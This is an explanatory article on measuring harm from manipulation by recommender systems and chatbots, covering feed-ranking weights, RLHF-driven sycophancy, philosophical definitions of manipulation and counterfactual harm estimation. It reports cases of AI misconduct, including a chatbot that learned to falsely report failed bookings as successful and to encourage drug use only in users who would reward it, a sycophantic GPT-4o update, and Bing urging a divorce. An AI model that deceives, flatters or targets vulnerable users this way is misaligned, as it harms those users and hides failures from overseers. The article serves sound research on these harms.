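# Measuring harm from manipulation by recommender systems and chatbots

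## Recommender systems, chatbots and the question of harm

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products a user sees, usually by predicting how that user will respond. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Both recommender systems and chatbots can change what people believe, want and do. Much of that influence is harmless or welcome, as when a feed keeps someone informed or a chatbot helps them fill in a tax form. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or degrades a person's reasoning, and scholars dispute whether it must also be hidden, intended or harmful. Measuring the harm requires settling part of that dispute first, then finding an effect that can be counted.

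### How a feed ranks posts

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces through published code how X, formerly Twitter, assembles the main timeline in four stages when a user opens it. The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from others. Machine-learning models then score each post by predicting the user's engagement, meaning recorded use such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Next, filters remove posts that are stale, unsafe or already familiar to the user. Finally, the software adds advertisements.

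The score is a weighted sum. If $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the user will take action $k$ (a like, a repost, a reply) and $w_k$ is the weight the platform puts on that action, the post's score is

$$S = \sum_k w_k p_k$$

Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that in 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose a pleasant post has predicted probabilities of 0.30 for a like, 0.02 for a repost and 0.005 for a reply from a given user. Its score is (0.30 × 0.5) + (0.02 × 1.0) + (0.005 × 13.5), or about 0.24. A quarrelsome post with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.02 scores about 0.31 and ranks higher, although the user is only a sixth as likely to like it. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0. If the other two weights stay the same, the pleasant post now ranks higher, with about 0.20 against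 0.14, even though the user and the posts haven't changed. Li and Gao therefore treat the predictions as forecasting and the weights as the platform's own judgment.

Predicted blocks, mutes and reports enter the sum too, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains, so the formula does register some kinds of annoyance. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described the general design as standard among major platforms in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

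Video feeds rely more on watch time. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, trained a working feed by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The engineers compare how long a user watched a video with how long the same user watched earlier videos of similar length. Viewings in the top quarter by that measure earn +1, pressing "dislike" earns −1, and everything else earns 0. They chose watch time because it is plentiful and tracks the company's most important figures, such as time spent in the app.

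Operators then test a new ranker on live users. LinkedIn's latest one raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments or reshares by 3.52%, as Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review by academics and platform staff. Platforms also put weight on quality ratings and survey answers, and *Recommended Selves* (2026) repeats a fair warning that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement".

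A recommender system can take up a user's whole evening without anyone intending it to. If anger draws replies, models that predict replies will score angry posts highly, whether or not anyone at the company has noticed the pattern. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of a recommender that learns to start people on a long video series because viewers who have already put hours into it feel they should go on. Software might build habits in users if it optimises weeks of use, but not if it optimises a single click.

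### How a chatbot learns from approval

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI turns a text predictor into ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. Then it gives the model prompts, scores the replies using several reward signals (whether they are correct, safe and liked by users) and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring replies more likely.

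Human approval often enters through comparisons. A rater sees two answers and picks one. From many such picks developers fit a reward function $r$, commonly so that the probability of a rater preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. An answer with one point more reward then wins about 73% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what optimising against such a reward does to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the idealised case the trained model gives answer $y$ with probability proportional to

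$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability before this training and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose the model starts out agreeing with a certain false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing answers earn one point more than correcting ones. At $\beta = 1$ the rate of agreement rises to 40%, and at $\beta = 2$ to 65%. Had the model almost never agreed at the start, the same pressure would have had little to work on.

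The evidence that raters favour agreement is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These gaps were often largest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. In an exception relevant to personal advice, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points when users made unsound claims about moral or interpersonal matters. Annotators in the Community Alignment collection slightly disfavoured it in such cases. Across 14 models, personalising responses by placing a matching user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

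In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions, though OpenAI wrote that it had not intended this. The company believed that the new signal and some other changes had together weakened the reward signal that kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial had liked the model, but some expert testers had thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

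The results are worse in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed and the model learned to report that the booking had gone through, because users gave poor ratings when told about an error. In another, the model played a therapist and learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft in users who would reward encouragement. It did this even when only 2% of users were like that, and behaved normally with the rest. The researchers acknowledge that one of their set-ups is unrealistic, but a model could learn the same behaviour from real users if just a few of them rated answers this way.

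The metrics a company tracks after release also influence how it develops the product. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, but the company does look at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. Users can return because the product was useful or because they have come to depend on it, and a count of return visits does not distinguish between these reasons.

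### Four features of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues wanted a description of manipulation that would fit cases like these, where no designer sets out to manipulate anyone. They took four features from earlier definitions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects, can reveal this incentive as a path from the system's choices, through the user's state, to the reward. A feed that maximises viewing over many weeks has such a path, because today's videos change the viewer in ways that affect how much they watch tomorrow. The system may still never learn to exploit the path if it has too little data or its training is weak.

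Intent, in their sense, separates a system that reliably acts on such an incentive from one that gives a bad reply by chance. A system has intent if an observer can understand it as planning around the effect of its behaviour on some objective. They add that this implies nothing about whether algorithms have minds and does not excuse the designers. One way to check for intent would be to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in ways that preserve its influence, but they found no agreed method.

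Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if the person knows and assents, and coercion if the person knows and does not assent. Asking users what they noticed is a poor way to measure covertness, because the question itself can suggest the idea to them. Specialists do not see everything either. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's running code depends on models, services, lists or settings that X has not released, and the parts that rank and filter posts are among the hardest to inspect.

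Measuring harm requires value judgements. Under the definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition requires a view of what is good for people and a picture of how the person would otherwise have changed. Some researchers try to estimate these "natural shifts". If a user left alone would have become more politically polarised, and the feed held that change back, then the feed has pushed the user off their natural course. Whether this harmed or helped the user is a political question that an estimate of natural shifts cannot answer. Other researchers list the parts of a person that a system should have no incentive to alter, such as moods or beliefs, but choosing what to list requires the same kind of judgement.

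Defining manipulation as all intentional influence, regardless of harm, would be too broad. It would include software that orders maths exercises so that students learn faster. The whole purpose of this software is to change what students believe, but a student can ask for it.

### Three decisions and two cases

So an evaluator cannot read harm off the system. Every measure of it rests on three decisions, which researchers do not always announce.

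- What kind of loss counts? It may be damage to a person's interests (what makes their life go well, such as health, money, time and relationships), frustration of their preferences (what they want), or loss of autonomy (governing their own beliefs, values and actions). Some writers also count the manipulative method itself as a harm, whatever follows from it.
- Compared with what? A loss is a loss relative to some other state of affairs, the baseline, and different baselines can give opposite verdicts.
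- Observed how? Nobody can see autonomy or well-being directly, so the evaluator needs a proxy, a quantity that can stand in for it, such as a survey score, a bank balance or minutes of use. Engagement is the cheapest proxy, though how well it reflects what people want is contested.

Two invented cases show how much a finding of harm depends on the definition of harm and the baseline. In the first, a user opens a video app at ten in the evening, meaning to stay ten minutes, and puts the phone down at midnight. Most of the videos were good, and many might earn +1 under Kuaishou's rule. An evaluator concerned with interests will ask about lost sleep. One concerned with preferences will ask whether the plan to stop after ten minutes outranks the repeated choice to go on. One concerned with autonomy will ask whether the user was still deciding anything by half past eleven. The user lost an hour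 and fifty minutes compared with the plan, but may have lost nothing compared with watching two hours of television.

In the second case, a user talks to a chatbot most nights for two months. The chatbot brings up a camera that costs a month's pay and gives reasons to buy it whenever the user hesitates. When the user complains about an old friend, the chatbot agrees, a little more warmly each time, that the friend does not deserve the user's loyalty. The user buys the camera and stops answering the friend's messages. The user gave nearly every reply a thumbs-up and, if asked, says they are glad of both decisions. The case is plausible, since *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) recounts how Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose and encouraged him to divorce his wife.

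### Randomised trials and effect sizes

Watching either user closely would not show that the software caused the loss. The first may sleep badly anyway. Lonely people may both talk to chatbots more and drift away from friends. Comparisons of heavy and light users always leave this uncertainty about cause. For example, MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* links extended daily use to worse outcomes but states that the link is not causal.

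A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to groups by chance. Suppose researchers randomly split 200 users of a video app into two groups of 100. One group keeps its usual feed, and the other gets a feed that stops after thirty minutes. Because the split is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including sleep and loneliness, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the feeds. After four weeks, everyone rates their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The group with the limit averages 7.0 and the other group averages 6.8.

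Whether a 0.2-point difference is large depends on how much people's scores vary, which the standard deviation measures. If it is 2 points here, the effect size is (7.0 − 6.8) / 2, or 0.1 standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare results from ten-point and hundred-point scales. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 moves the average person from the middle of the usual-feed group to about its 54th percentile. In a trial of 200 people, researchers could not distinguish this effect from chance, because the typical chance error in the difference is about 0.28 points. With 10,000 people in each group, the error shrinks to about 0.03 points, and the same difference would be easy to detect.

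Even a large trial comparing two feeds does not show how either compares with having no feed, and it can show that a feed lowered satisfaction without showing that manipulation was the cause. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom affect well-being or satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect. The harm may be slight, or it may be concentrated in a small group of users. Suppose a chatbot lowers the well-being of 2% of its users by two standard deviations and does not affect the rest. This is the share of users that the model of Williams and colleagues learned to single out. The average would fall by only 0.04 standard deviations, and a trial would need roughly ten thousand people in each group to detect the change reliably.

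## Whether manipulation must leave a person worse off

Carroll and colleagues included harm among the features of manipulation, but many philosophers would leave it out. If manipulation doesn't have to harm anyone, an evaluator can't only look for damage and has to examine the method too, even in conversations that ended well.

Suppose a smoker who has ignored twenty years of medical advice mentions the habit to a chatbot. The chatbot describes the smoker's nine-year-old daughter standing beside a hospital bed, and repeats this every evening. When the smoker keeps smoking, it replies that a parent who loved her would have stopped by now. The smoker quits after three weeks, and a year later is healthier, has more money and is grateful.

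### The argument that manipulation requires harm

Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, describes a "Harm-Based View" in order to reject it. Spelled out, the case for that view has three premises:

1. To call an influence manipulative is to criticise it.
2. In familiar cases the manipulator gains at the target's expense, and people object to that loss.
3. Where the target loses nothing, there is nothing left to object to.

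It follows that the chatbot did not manipulate the smoker, or at any rate not in a way that anyone needs to measure.

Gorin explains well why the second premise is so often true. People tend to resort to manipulation when they expect reasons to fail, and reasons often fail because the proposal is bad for the other person. A sensible user will not spend a month's pay on a camera they don't need after hearing the honest case for it, so a seller who wants the money has to try something else.

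The third premise has far less support. In the March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle finds few if any defences of the claim that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. He points to the debate over nudges, small changes in how options appear that steer people towards better choices. Critics call some nudges manipulative, and defenders can't answer them just by showing that the nudges did people good. Noggle does allow that manipulation is worse when it causes harm.

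The weaker conclusion, about what needs measuring, is harder to dismiss. A regulator with a small budget can accept that the smoker has a complaint and still spend the money on people who lost their savings. The EU's AI Act takes roughly this approach. It prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

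### The argument that manipulation can help its target

The opposing argument starts from the method:

1. An influence is manipulative because of the way it works on a person.
2. An influence can work in that way and leave the person better off.
3. That person can still have a fair complaint about it.

If all three are true, neither manipulation nor its wrongness depends on harm.

Gorin supports the second premise with the case of Mildred, who has dementia and what looks like an infection. Her son cannot persuade her to go to hospital. She sometimes mistakes him for her dead husband, so he waits until she does, plays the part and tells her to go. Gorin thinks it is clear that the son manipulated her, that he did not mean to harm her, and that he probably did not harm her. Barnhill's lighter example, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, is a heart patient who refuses his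 medicine until a nurse flirtatiously asks whether he is going to make her beg.

The third premise is more contentious. Noggle imagines Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving, who manipulates her into staying away. Few people would condemn Irving on balance, but if a frank talk would have worked as well, it seems he should have chosen that instead. Philosophers call this a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counts against an act even when something else outweighs it. A *prima facie* wrong is only a presumption, which the right circumstances cancel completely. Noggle leans towards combining the two ideas. On this view, a playwright who works on the audience's emotions or a footballer who feints does nothing wrong, whereas Irving does something regrettable for a good enough reason.

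On this combined view, it matters whether the smoker asked for the treatment. Someone who tells a chatbot to be merciless about cigarettes has arguably cancelled the presumption, as a theatregoer does by buying a ticket, but someone who only mentioned smoking in passing has not. An evaluator can usually tell from the transcript whether the smoker asked, without knowing anything about the smoker's health.

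### Barnhill on self-interest

Nobody has yet shown that frightening a smoker is manipulation. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs work on the emotions and may teach the viewer nothing new, yet Noggle doubts that they are manipulative. Barnhill's account offers a way to decide whether they are. She starts from Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which defines manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. For example, a belief should be true and relevant, and an emotion should fit the situation.

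Barnhill thinks this definition is too broad. In one of her examples, an adviser tells a president that looking tough will win him re-election. The president may become more self-interested than he ought to be, and so fall short of an ideal, but the adviser has only told him what is in his interest. A colleague who gets the same decision out of him by flattering his self-image as a tough man is manipulating him. So she adds that the lapse must be of a kind "typically not in her self-interest", or likely not to be in the target's interest in the circumstances.

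The word "typically" in Barnhill's definition links manipulation to harm without requiring harm in every case. In her example of the nurse, giving in to flirtation served the heart patient well, but it is usually a poor way to make medical decisions. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, summarises Barnhill as holding that manipulation must hurt the target's self-interest, but then her own example would not count as manipulation.

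Barnhill also contrasts two uses of guilt. A father talks his daughter out of a holiday in Brazil by repeating that her parents will be sick with fear. When the same father learns that she has embezzled money, he tells her all weekend that it was wrong until she gives it back. Barnhill counts only the talk about the holiday as manipulation, presumably because the daughter has something to feel guilty about when she embezzles.

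Barnhill's account distinguishes between the messages to the smoker, even though they led to the same good result. The hospital scene may produce fear roughly in proportion to the danger, which is not a lapse. The remark about a parent's love suggests that the smoker doesn't love the child, and it produces guilt that the facts don't support. An evaluator who follows Barnhill would flag the remark but might pass the scene. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs to know how dangerous smoking is for this person, which a list of forbidden phrases can't supply.

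### Other accounts of the wrong

Gorin argues that neither harm nor loss of autonomy is what makes manipulation wrong. In his example, a cafeteria manager who knows that people take what they see first puts the most profitable dishes at the front. Gorin thinks "at least some" customers have been manipulated and that, intuitively, they have kept their autonomy. He thinks the fault lies in deliberately influencing people through a process that does not track reasons. The manager would have put the salads first if they had been more profitable, whatever his customers had reason to eat.

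Klenk turns a similar idea into a test of whether the influencer would have switched methods if the chosen one had not revealed any reasons. A persuader would have switched, because persuaders choose a method to help the other person see their reasons, while manipulators choose whatever works. Even a sound argument can fail this test. Klenk's example is a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives excellent arguments for protecting it because voters like those arguments. In Klenk (2021), *(Online) manipulation*, he calls this careless influence and applies the idea to digital systems.

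By this test, a chatbot that maximises the number of people who quit smoking could manipulate them even if it sent only accurate statistics, as long as it would have sent horror stories had those worked better. An evaluator could check for this by giving the chatbot simulated smokers who respond only to horror stories and seeing whether it starts sending them. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings would do badly on such a check, because it learned to encourage drug use only in users who would reward it.

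But almost any system that learns from clicks or ratings alone will fail this test, whether it recommends a scam or a maths exercise. Klenk treats manipulation as yes-or-no and leaves the moral verdict to context, since parents often manipulate small children and lovers manipulate each other without doing wrong. It is also unclear whether software can be careless. Noggle suggests tracing the fault to designers who took too little care to keep the system from manipulating people.

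The philosopher Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is wrong in itself. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) sets out her view in order to criticise it. Gibert holds that manipulating someone is wrong if and only if it infringes some other right the person has against interference, and that this infringement is what makes it wrong. She supports her view with cases she finds harmless. A saleswoman shows a customer suits before sweaters so that the sweaters seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent into reckless shots. A negotiator plays on a hostage-taker's fragile pride to get him to surrender, and no one owes him an apology afterwards.

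An evaluator who agreed with Gibert would check the smoker's transcript for infringed rights. Inventing an alarming test result would infringe a right not to be misled, and continuing after the smoker had said to stop might infringe a right to be left alone. Scaring the smoker with accurate information would infringe no rights if the smoker welcomed the scare.

Parmer replies that nobody apologises to a hostage-taker for locking him up either, even though locking people up is wrong by default. He also objects that Gibert has no general theory of which rights people have, so she adds them as cases require. The second objection is more damaging for measurement, because two evaluators with different lists of rights would get different counts from the same transcripts.

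A chatbot can also steer people by leaving something out. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers a persuader who believes a conclusion, argues for it honestly, and hides a true fact that might lead the listener astray. Suppose a chatbot urging a smoker to quit never mentions that people often gain weight afterward, because it predicts that the smoker would make too much of it. Breakey argues that hiding such a fact wrongs the listener, who did not consent to a filtered case and could have weighed the fact. The omission would not be manipulation of this kind if the listener had compelling reason to expect a one-sided case, as a user of an app that openly campaigns against smoking might. An evaluator who counts manipulative sentences will miss the omission, because no sentence in the conversation is frightening or guilt-inducing.

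### Process harm and outcome harm

Researchers who test AI systems have mostly dealt with this dispute by counting both harm from the manipulative method and harm from the result of persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls the first *process harm* and the second *outcome harm*. It classifies a system's output as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making.

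Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. In one of their examples, an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and the person develops an eating disorder, which is an outcome harm with no process harm. If the guilt trip was manipulative, the smoker's case is a process harm with no outcome harm. Real conversations often mix rational persuasion with manipulation. A fitness coach may cite solid research on exercise and also shame a client about their body, so an evaluator has to score the two separately.

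El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm, partly for practical reasons. Outcomes depend heavily on the person. For example, advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Outcomes also have many causes, while developers can address a model's methods immediately. Companies had mostly been policing outcomes. Long, responsive conversations also let a system adjust its approach in steps too small to notice.

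Their other two reasons are more open to doubt. They expect process harm to lead to outcome harm, because people make worse choices when their reasoning has suffered. That is plausible but needs evidence. They also write that there is "widespread consensus" against the harms of the manipulative process, but Noggle's survey of the field shows less agreement. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation is not even typically bad, since it includes many of the small non-rational influences that reduce awkwardness between people.

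Akbulut and colleagues used this distinction in experiments. They hold that manipulation always creates process harm, but creates outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting change goes against the person's self-interest. They count how often a model uses manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, as a proxy for process harm. Their proxy for outcome harm is a change in what people believe or do. That change alone doesn't show whether someone is worse off, because the smoker who quits and a borrower who takes a ruinous loan have both changed their behavior.

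Some work uses "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably, which makes harm part of the definition. Gorin had already called it implausible to stipulate that manipulating someone automatically harms them. The disagreement is partly over the word "harm", since both sides could accept that a manipulated smoker's life went better and that the smoker still has a complaint. The definition matters when results are added up, because a total that counts a clumsy guilt trip and the loss of a month's pay as one harm each is not very informative.

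### A definition based on benefit to the system

Kenton and colleagues, in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), drop harm to the person and look at what the system gains. On their definition, a language model's communication is manipulative if a human registers something from the model and responds in a way that benefits it, as a result of at least one of these causes:

- the communication bypassed the human's rational deliberation;
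- the human adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion;
- the human is under pressure, because the model will impose some cost if they don't comply.

A companion chatbot that threatens to stop talking to a user who won't do as it suggests would meet the pressure condition. Each cause corresponds to one of the main philosophical theories of manipulation, and Kenton and colleagues join them with "or" because each theory alone leaves out familiar tactics. The definition does not require intent. Benefit means, roughly, a better score on whatever objective the developers gave the model, which evaluators can often look up. The benefit requirement is meant to separate behaviour that training encourages from random error.

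They concede that the definition is too broad. It covers frightening images of what smoking does, stories that play on the emotions, jokes that depend on a moment's false belief, and plot twists. They accept these false positives because, for safety, they would rather know about such behaviour even when it does people good. An exemption for content clearly labelled as entertainment might remove some of them. Without such an exemption, a chatbot that people use to write thrillers could look more manipulative than one that sells bad loans.

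If the chatbot learns from users' ratings, whether the smoker's case counts as manipulation can, oddly, depend on the rating. The grateful smoker gives a thumbs-up, which benefits the model, so the case can count as manipulation. If the smoker had quit just the same but given a thumbs-down out of resentment, the same messages would count as an error.

### When the attempt fails

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells three users that only one camera is left at the current price. Ana closes the app without reading the message. Ben reads it, worries about it all evening and decides not to buy. Chloe buys the camera.

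Only Chloe loses money. Ben's reasoning suffered for an evening although his decision did not change. Nothing happened to Ana at all, and it is odd to say that the message harmed her autonomy. Akbulut and colleagues nonetheless write that attempts can harm people "regardless of their impact". That fits Ben. With Ana it makes more sense to say that the chatbot behaved badly. Klenk reports that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, reserve the word for schemes that succeed, whereas Barnhill uses it for attempts as well. The accounts therefore give different scores for a pitch that fails:

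| Account | What an evaluator counts | Score for a failed pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-Based View | Losses that the influence caused | Zero for Ana; Ben's anxiety may count |
| Barnhill | Efforts to produce a lapse of a kind that is usually bad for people | Counts |
| Klenk | Methods chosen without regard to whether they reveal reasons | Counts |
| Gibert, as Parmer reports her | Influences on reasoning that infringe a right | Zero for Ana; Ben may count |
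| Kenton and colleagues | Responses that benefit the system through one of the three causes | Zero, unless the response benefits the system in some other way |
| Akbulut and colleagues, process | Manipulative cues in the model's messages | Counts in full |
| Akbulut and colleagues, outcome | Changes of belief or behaviour | Zero if neither changes |

Even an evaluator who cares only about harm has a reason to record failed attempts at manipulation, because each attempt carries a risk of harm. Aviation authorities investigate near misses for the same reason. If one manipulative message in fifty leads to a needless purchase of 1,000 euros, the expected loss is 20 euros per message, whoever receives it.

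What we count can change which product looks worse. Suppose two chatbots each hold 1,000 conversations. Chatbot A uses manipulative cues in 300 of them and changes 30 decisions as a result, 10 for the worse and 20 for the better. Chatbot B uses them in 100 and changes 40 decisions, 30 for the worse and 10 for the better. A is three times as bad as B if we count attempts, but only a third as bad if we count people left worse off. If benefits may offset harms and every decision matters equally, A does more good than harm, a conclusion that someone who takes the smoker's complaint seriously will not accept.

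The number of attempts is a fair guide to harm only if attempts succeed at a steady rate. In this example, an attempt by B is nine times as likely to leave someone worse off as an attempt by A. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success in changing people's beliefs or behaviour, so an evaluator can't use the number of attempts to calculate how many people were left worse off.

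## Worse off compared with what

To count the people a system leaves worse off, an evaluator has to specify what their situation is being compared with. Philosophers usually say that an action harms people if and only if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the counterfactual comparative account and describe it as the most widely accepted definition of harm. For the user who put the phone down at midnight, the comparison is with the same evening if they had not opened the app.

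A before-and-after comparison can give a different answer from a comparison with what would have happened without the system. Someone whose savings fall from 5,000 to 4,000 euros while using a budgeting chatbot has lost money. But if their savings would have fallen to 3,000 euros without the chatbot, it left them 1,000 euros better off.

### Preemption and failure to benefit

One well-known problem for the comparative account is preemption, where something else would have done the damage anyway. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, retell a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so on the comparative account the heart attack did not harm him. Competing apps raise the same problem. If an app keeps a user up until midnight,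 but a rival app would otherwise have done so, the account implies that the first app did no harm. The rival's makers could make the same argument on an evening when their app kept the user up.

Another problem is that the account counts some failures to benefit as harms. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the account Batman harmed him, though most people would say that Batman merely didn't do him a favour. The same would apply to a video app that showed its user football when it could have taught them Spanish. Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

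Richens and colleagues think the account still works if the evaluator specifies a default action for comparison. Nobody expects Batman to give away his clubs, so the default is to keep them, and keeping them does no harm. If he were a shop assistant and Robin had paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over.

To handle preemption, Richens and colleagues let the evaluator count only some of the routes by which an action affects a person. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have. Alice's theft also prevented Eve's. If the evaluator ignores that effect, Bob would have kept his clubs had Alice not taken them, so Alice harmed him. The formal definition doesn't specify when to ignore a route. They compare a thief who takes one dollar from a man about to lose two to a better thief with someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases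 have the same causal structure, but Richens and colleagues think the thief harmed the man and the shooter did not, in the morally relevant sense, harm the captive. An app that holds a user until midnight, when a rival would have held them until one, seems closer to the thief, because its makers weren't trying to spare the user anything.

### A formula for counterfactual harm

With a default action in place, Richens and colleagues can put a number on harm. For outcomes that can be listed, their formula comes to

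$$h = \sum_{j} p_j\,\max(0,\ u_j-u)$$

Here $u$ is the utility of the outcome that followed the action, a number for how good it is for the person. The sum runs over every outcome $j$ that the default action might have produced, and $u_j$ is the utility of that outcome. The weight $p_j$ is the probability that the default would have led to outcome $j$, given the action taken, what followed, and whatever is known about the person that the action could not affect. Calculating $p_j$ requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each person's outcome depends on the action and on unobserved characteristics. The "max" replaces negative differences with zero, so a chance that the person would have done worse under the default cannot offset a chance that they would have done better.

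Swapping the two utilities in the formula for harm gives the formula for benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected utility of the action minus that of the default. The same difference can therefore come from a small benefit and no harm, or from a large benefit and a slightly smaller harm.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the 20% who are allergic to it. Recovery scores 1, death scores 0, and the default is no treatment. Harm is then the probability that a patient dies with treatment but would have lived without it. It is zero for treatment 1. For treatment 2 it is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, if allergic patients are as likely as anyone else to recover untreated. Benefit is the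 probability that a patient lives with treatment but would have died without it, which is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. After subtracting harm, both treatments are 0.3 better than no treatment.

The same can happen with chatbots. Suppose 10,000 people are in debt, and 5,000 of them would clear their debts within a year on their own. Chatbot A gives sound but dull advice. Chatbot B is more persuasive, but it talks some people into purchases they cannot afford. Chatbot C pushes purchases as hard as Chatbot B and gives worse advice.

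| | Out of debt after a year | In debt without it, cleared with it | Cleared without it, in debt with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 5,000 | – | – |
| Chatbot A | 6,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Chatbot B | 6,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Chatbot C | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

A and B both produce an average gain of ten percentage points, but A harms nobody while B harms a fifth of its users. C has an average effect of zero and also harms a fifth of its users.

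### Why a trial cannot count the harmed

An evaluator wants the last two columns of the table, but no trial can supply them. A randomised trial shows how many people clear their debts with the chatbot and how many do so without it, but never both outcomes for the same person. In a trial of C, half of each group would end the year out of debt, which is what researchers would also see if C had no effect on anyone.

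Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, makes this point about the tests that online platforms run on their users. If half of users click under the old design and half under the new one, the change may have affected nobody. It may also have won over half of all users and put off the other half. What the data do give is a range. Let $\mu_0$ be the share of people with a good outcome without the system and $\mu_1$ the share with it. Then the fraction harmed lies between

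$$\max(0,\ \mu_0-\mu_1) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(\mu_0,\ 1-\mu_1)$$

The lower limit holds because a ten-point fall in good outcomes means that at least 10% of people lost one. The upper limit holds because a harmed person must be among those who would have done well without the system and also among those who do badly with it. For C the range runs from 0 to 50%. For both A and B it runs from 0 to 40%, so researchers could not tell the harmless chatbot from the harmful one even with a million participants. More participants reduce the chance error in $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ but do not narrow the range. Kallus proves that the fraction of people harmed can be determined exactly only when the outcome under one of the options is certain for people with the same recorded characteristics.

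Knowing more about the participants narrows the range. Suppose a questionnaire at the start of C's trial sorts people into equal groups of cautious and impulsive users, and that half of each group would clear their debts unaided. With C, 80% of the cautious users clear their debts, but only 20% of the impulsive users do. Applying the limits to each group and averaging puts the share harmed between 15% and 35%, so the researchers know that C harms at least 1,500 of the 10,000. Kallus did something similar with a French trial of help for the unemployed. Moving people from private to public job counselling would slightly raise the average rate of re-employment, but Kallus showed that the move must also leave some people jobless who would otherwise have found work within six months, though not which people.

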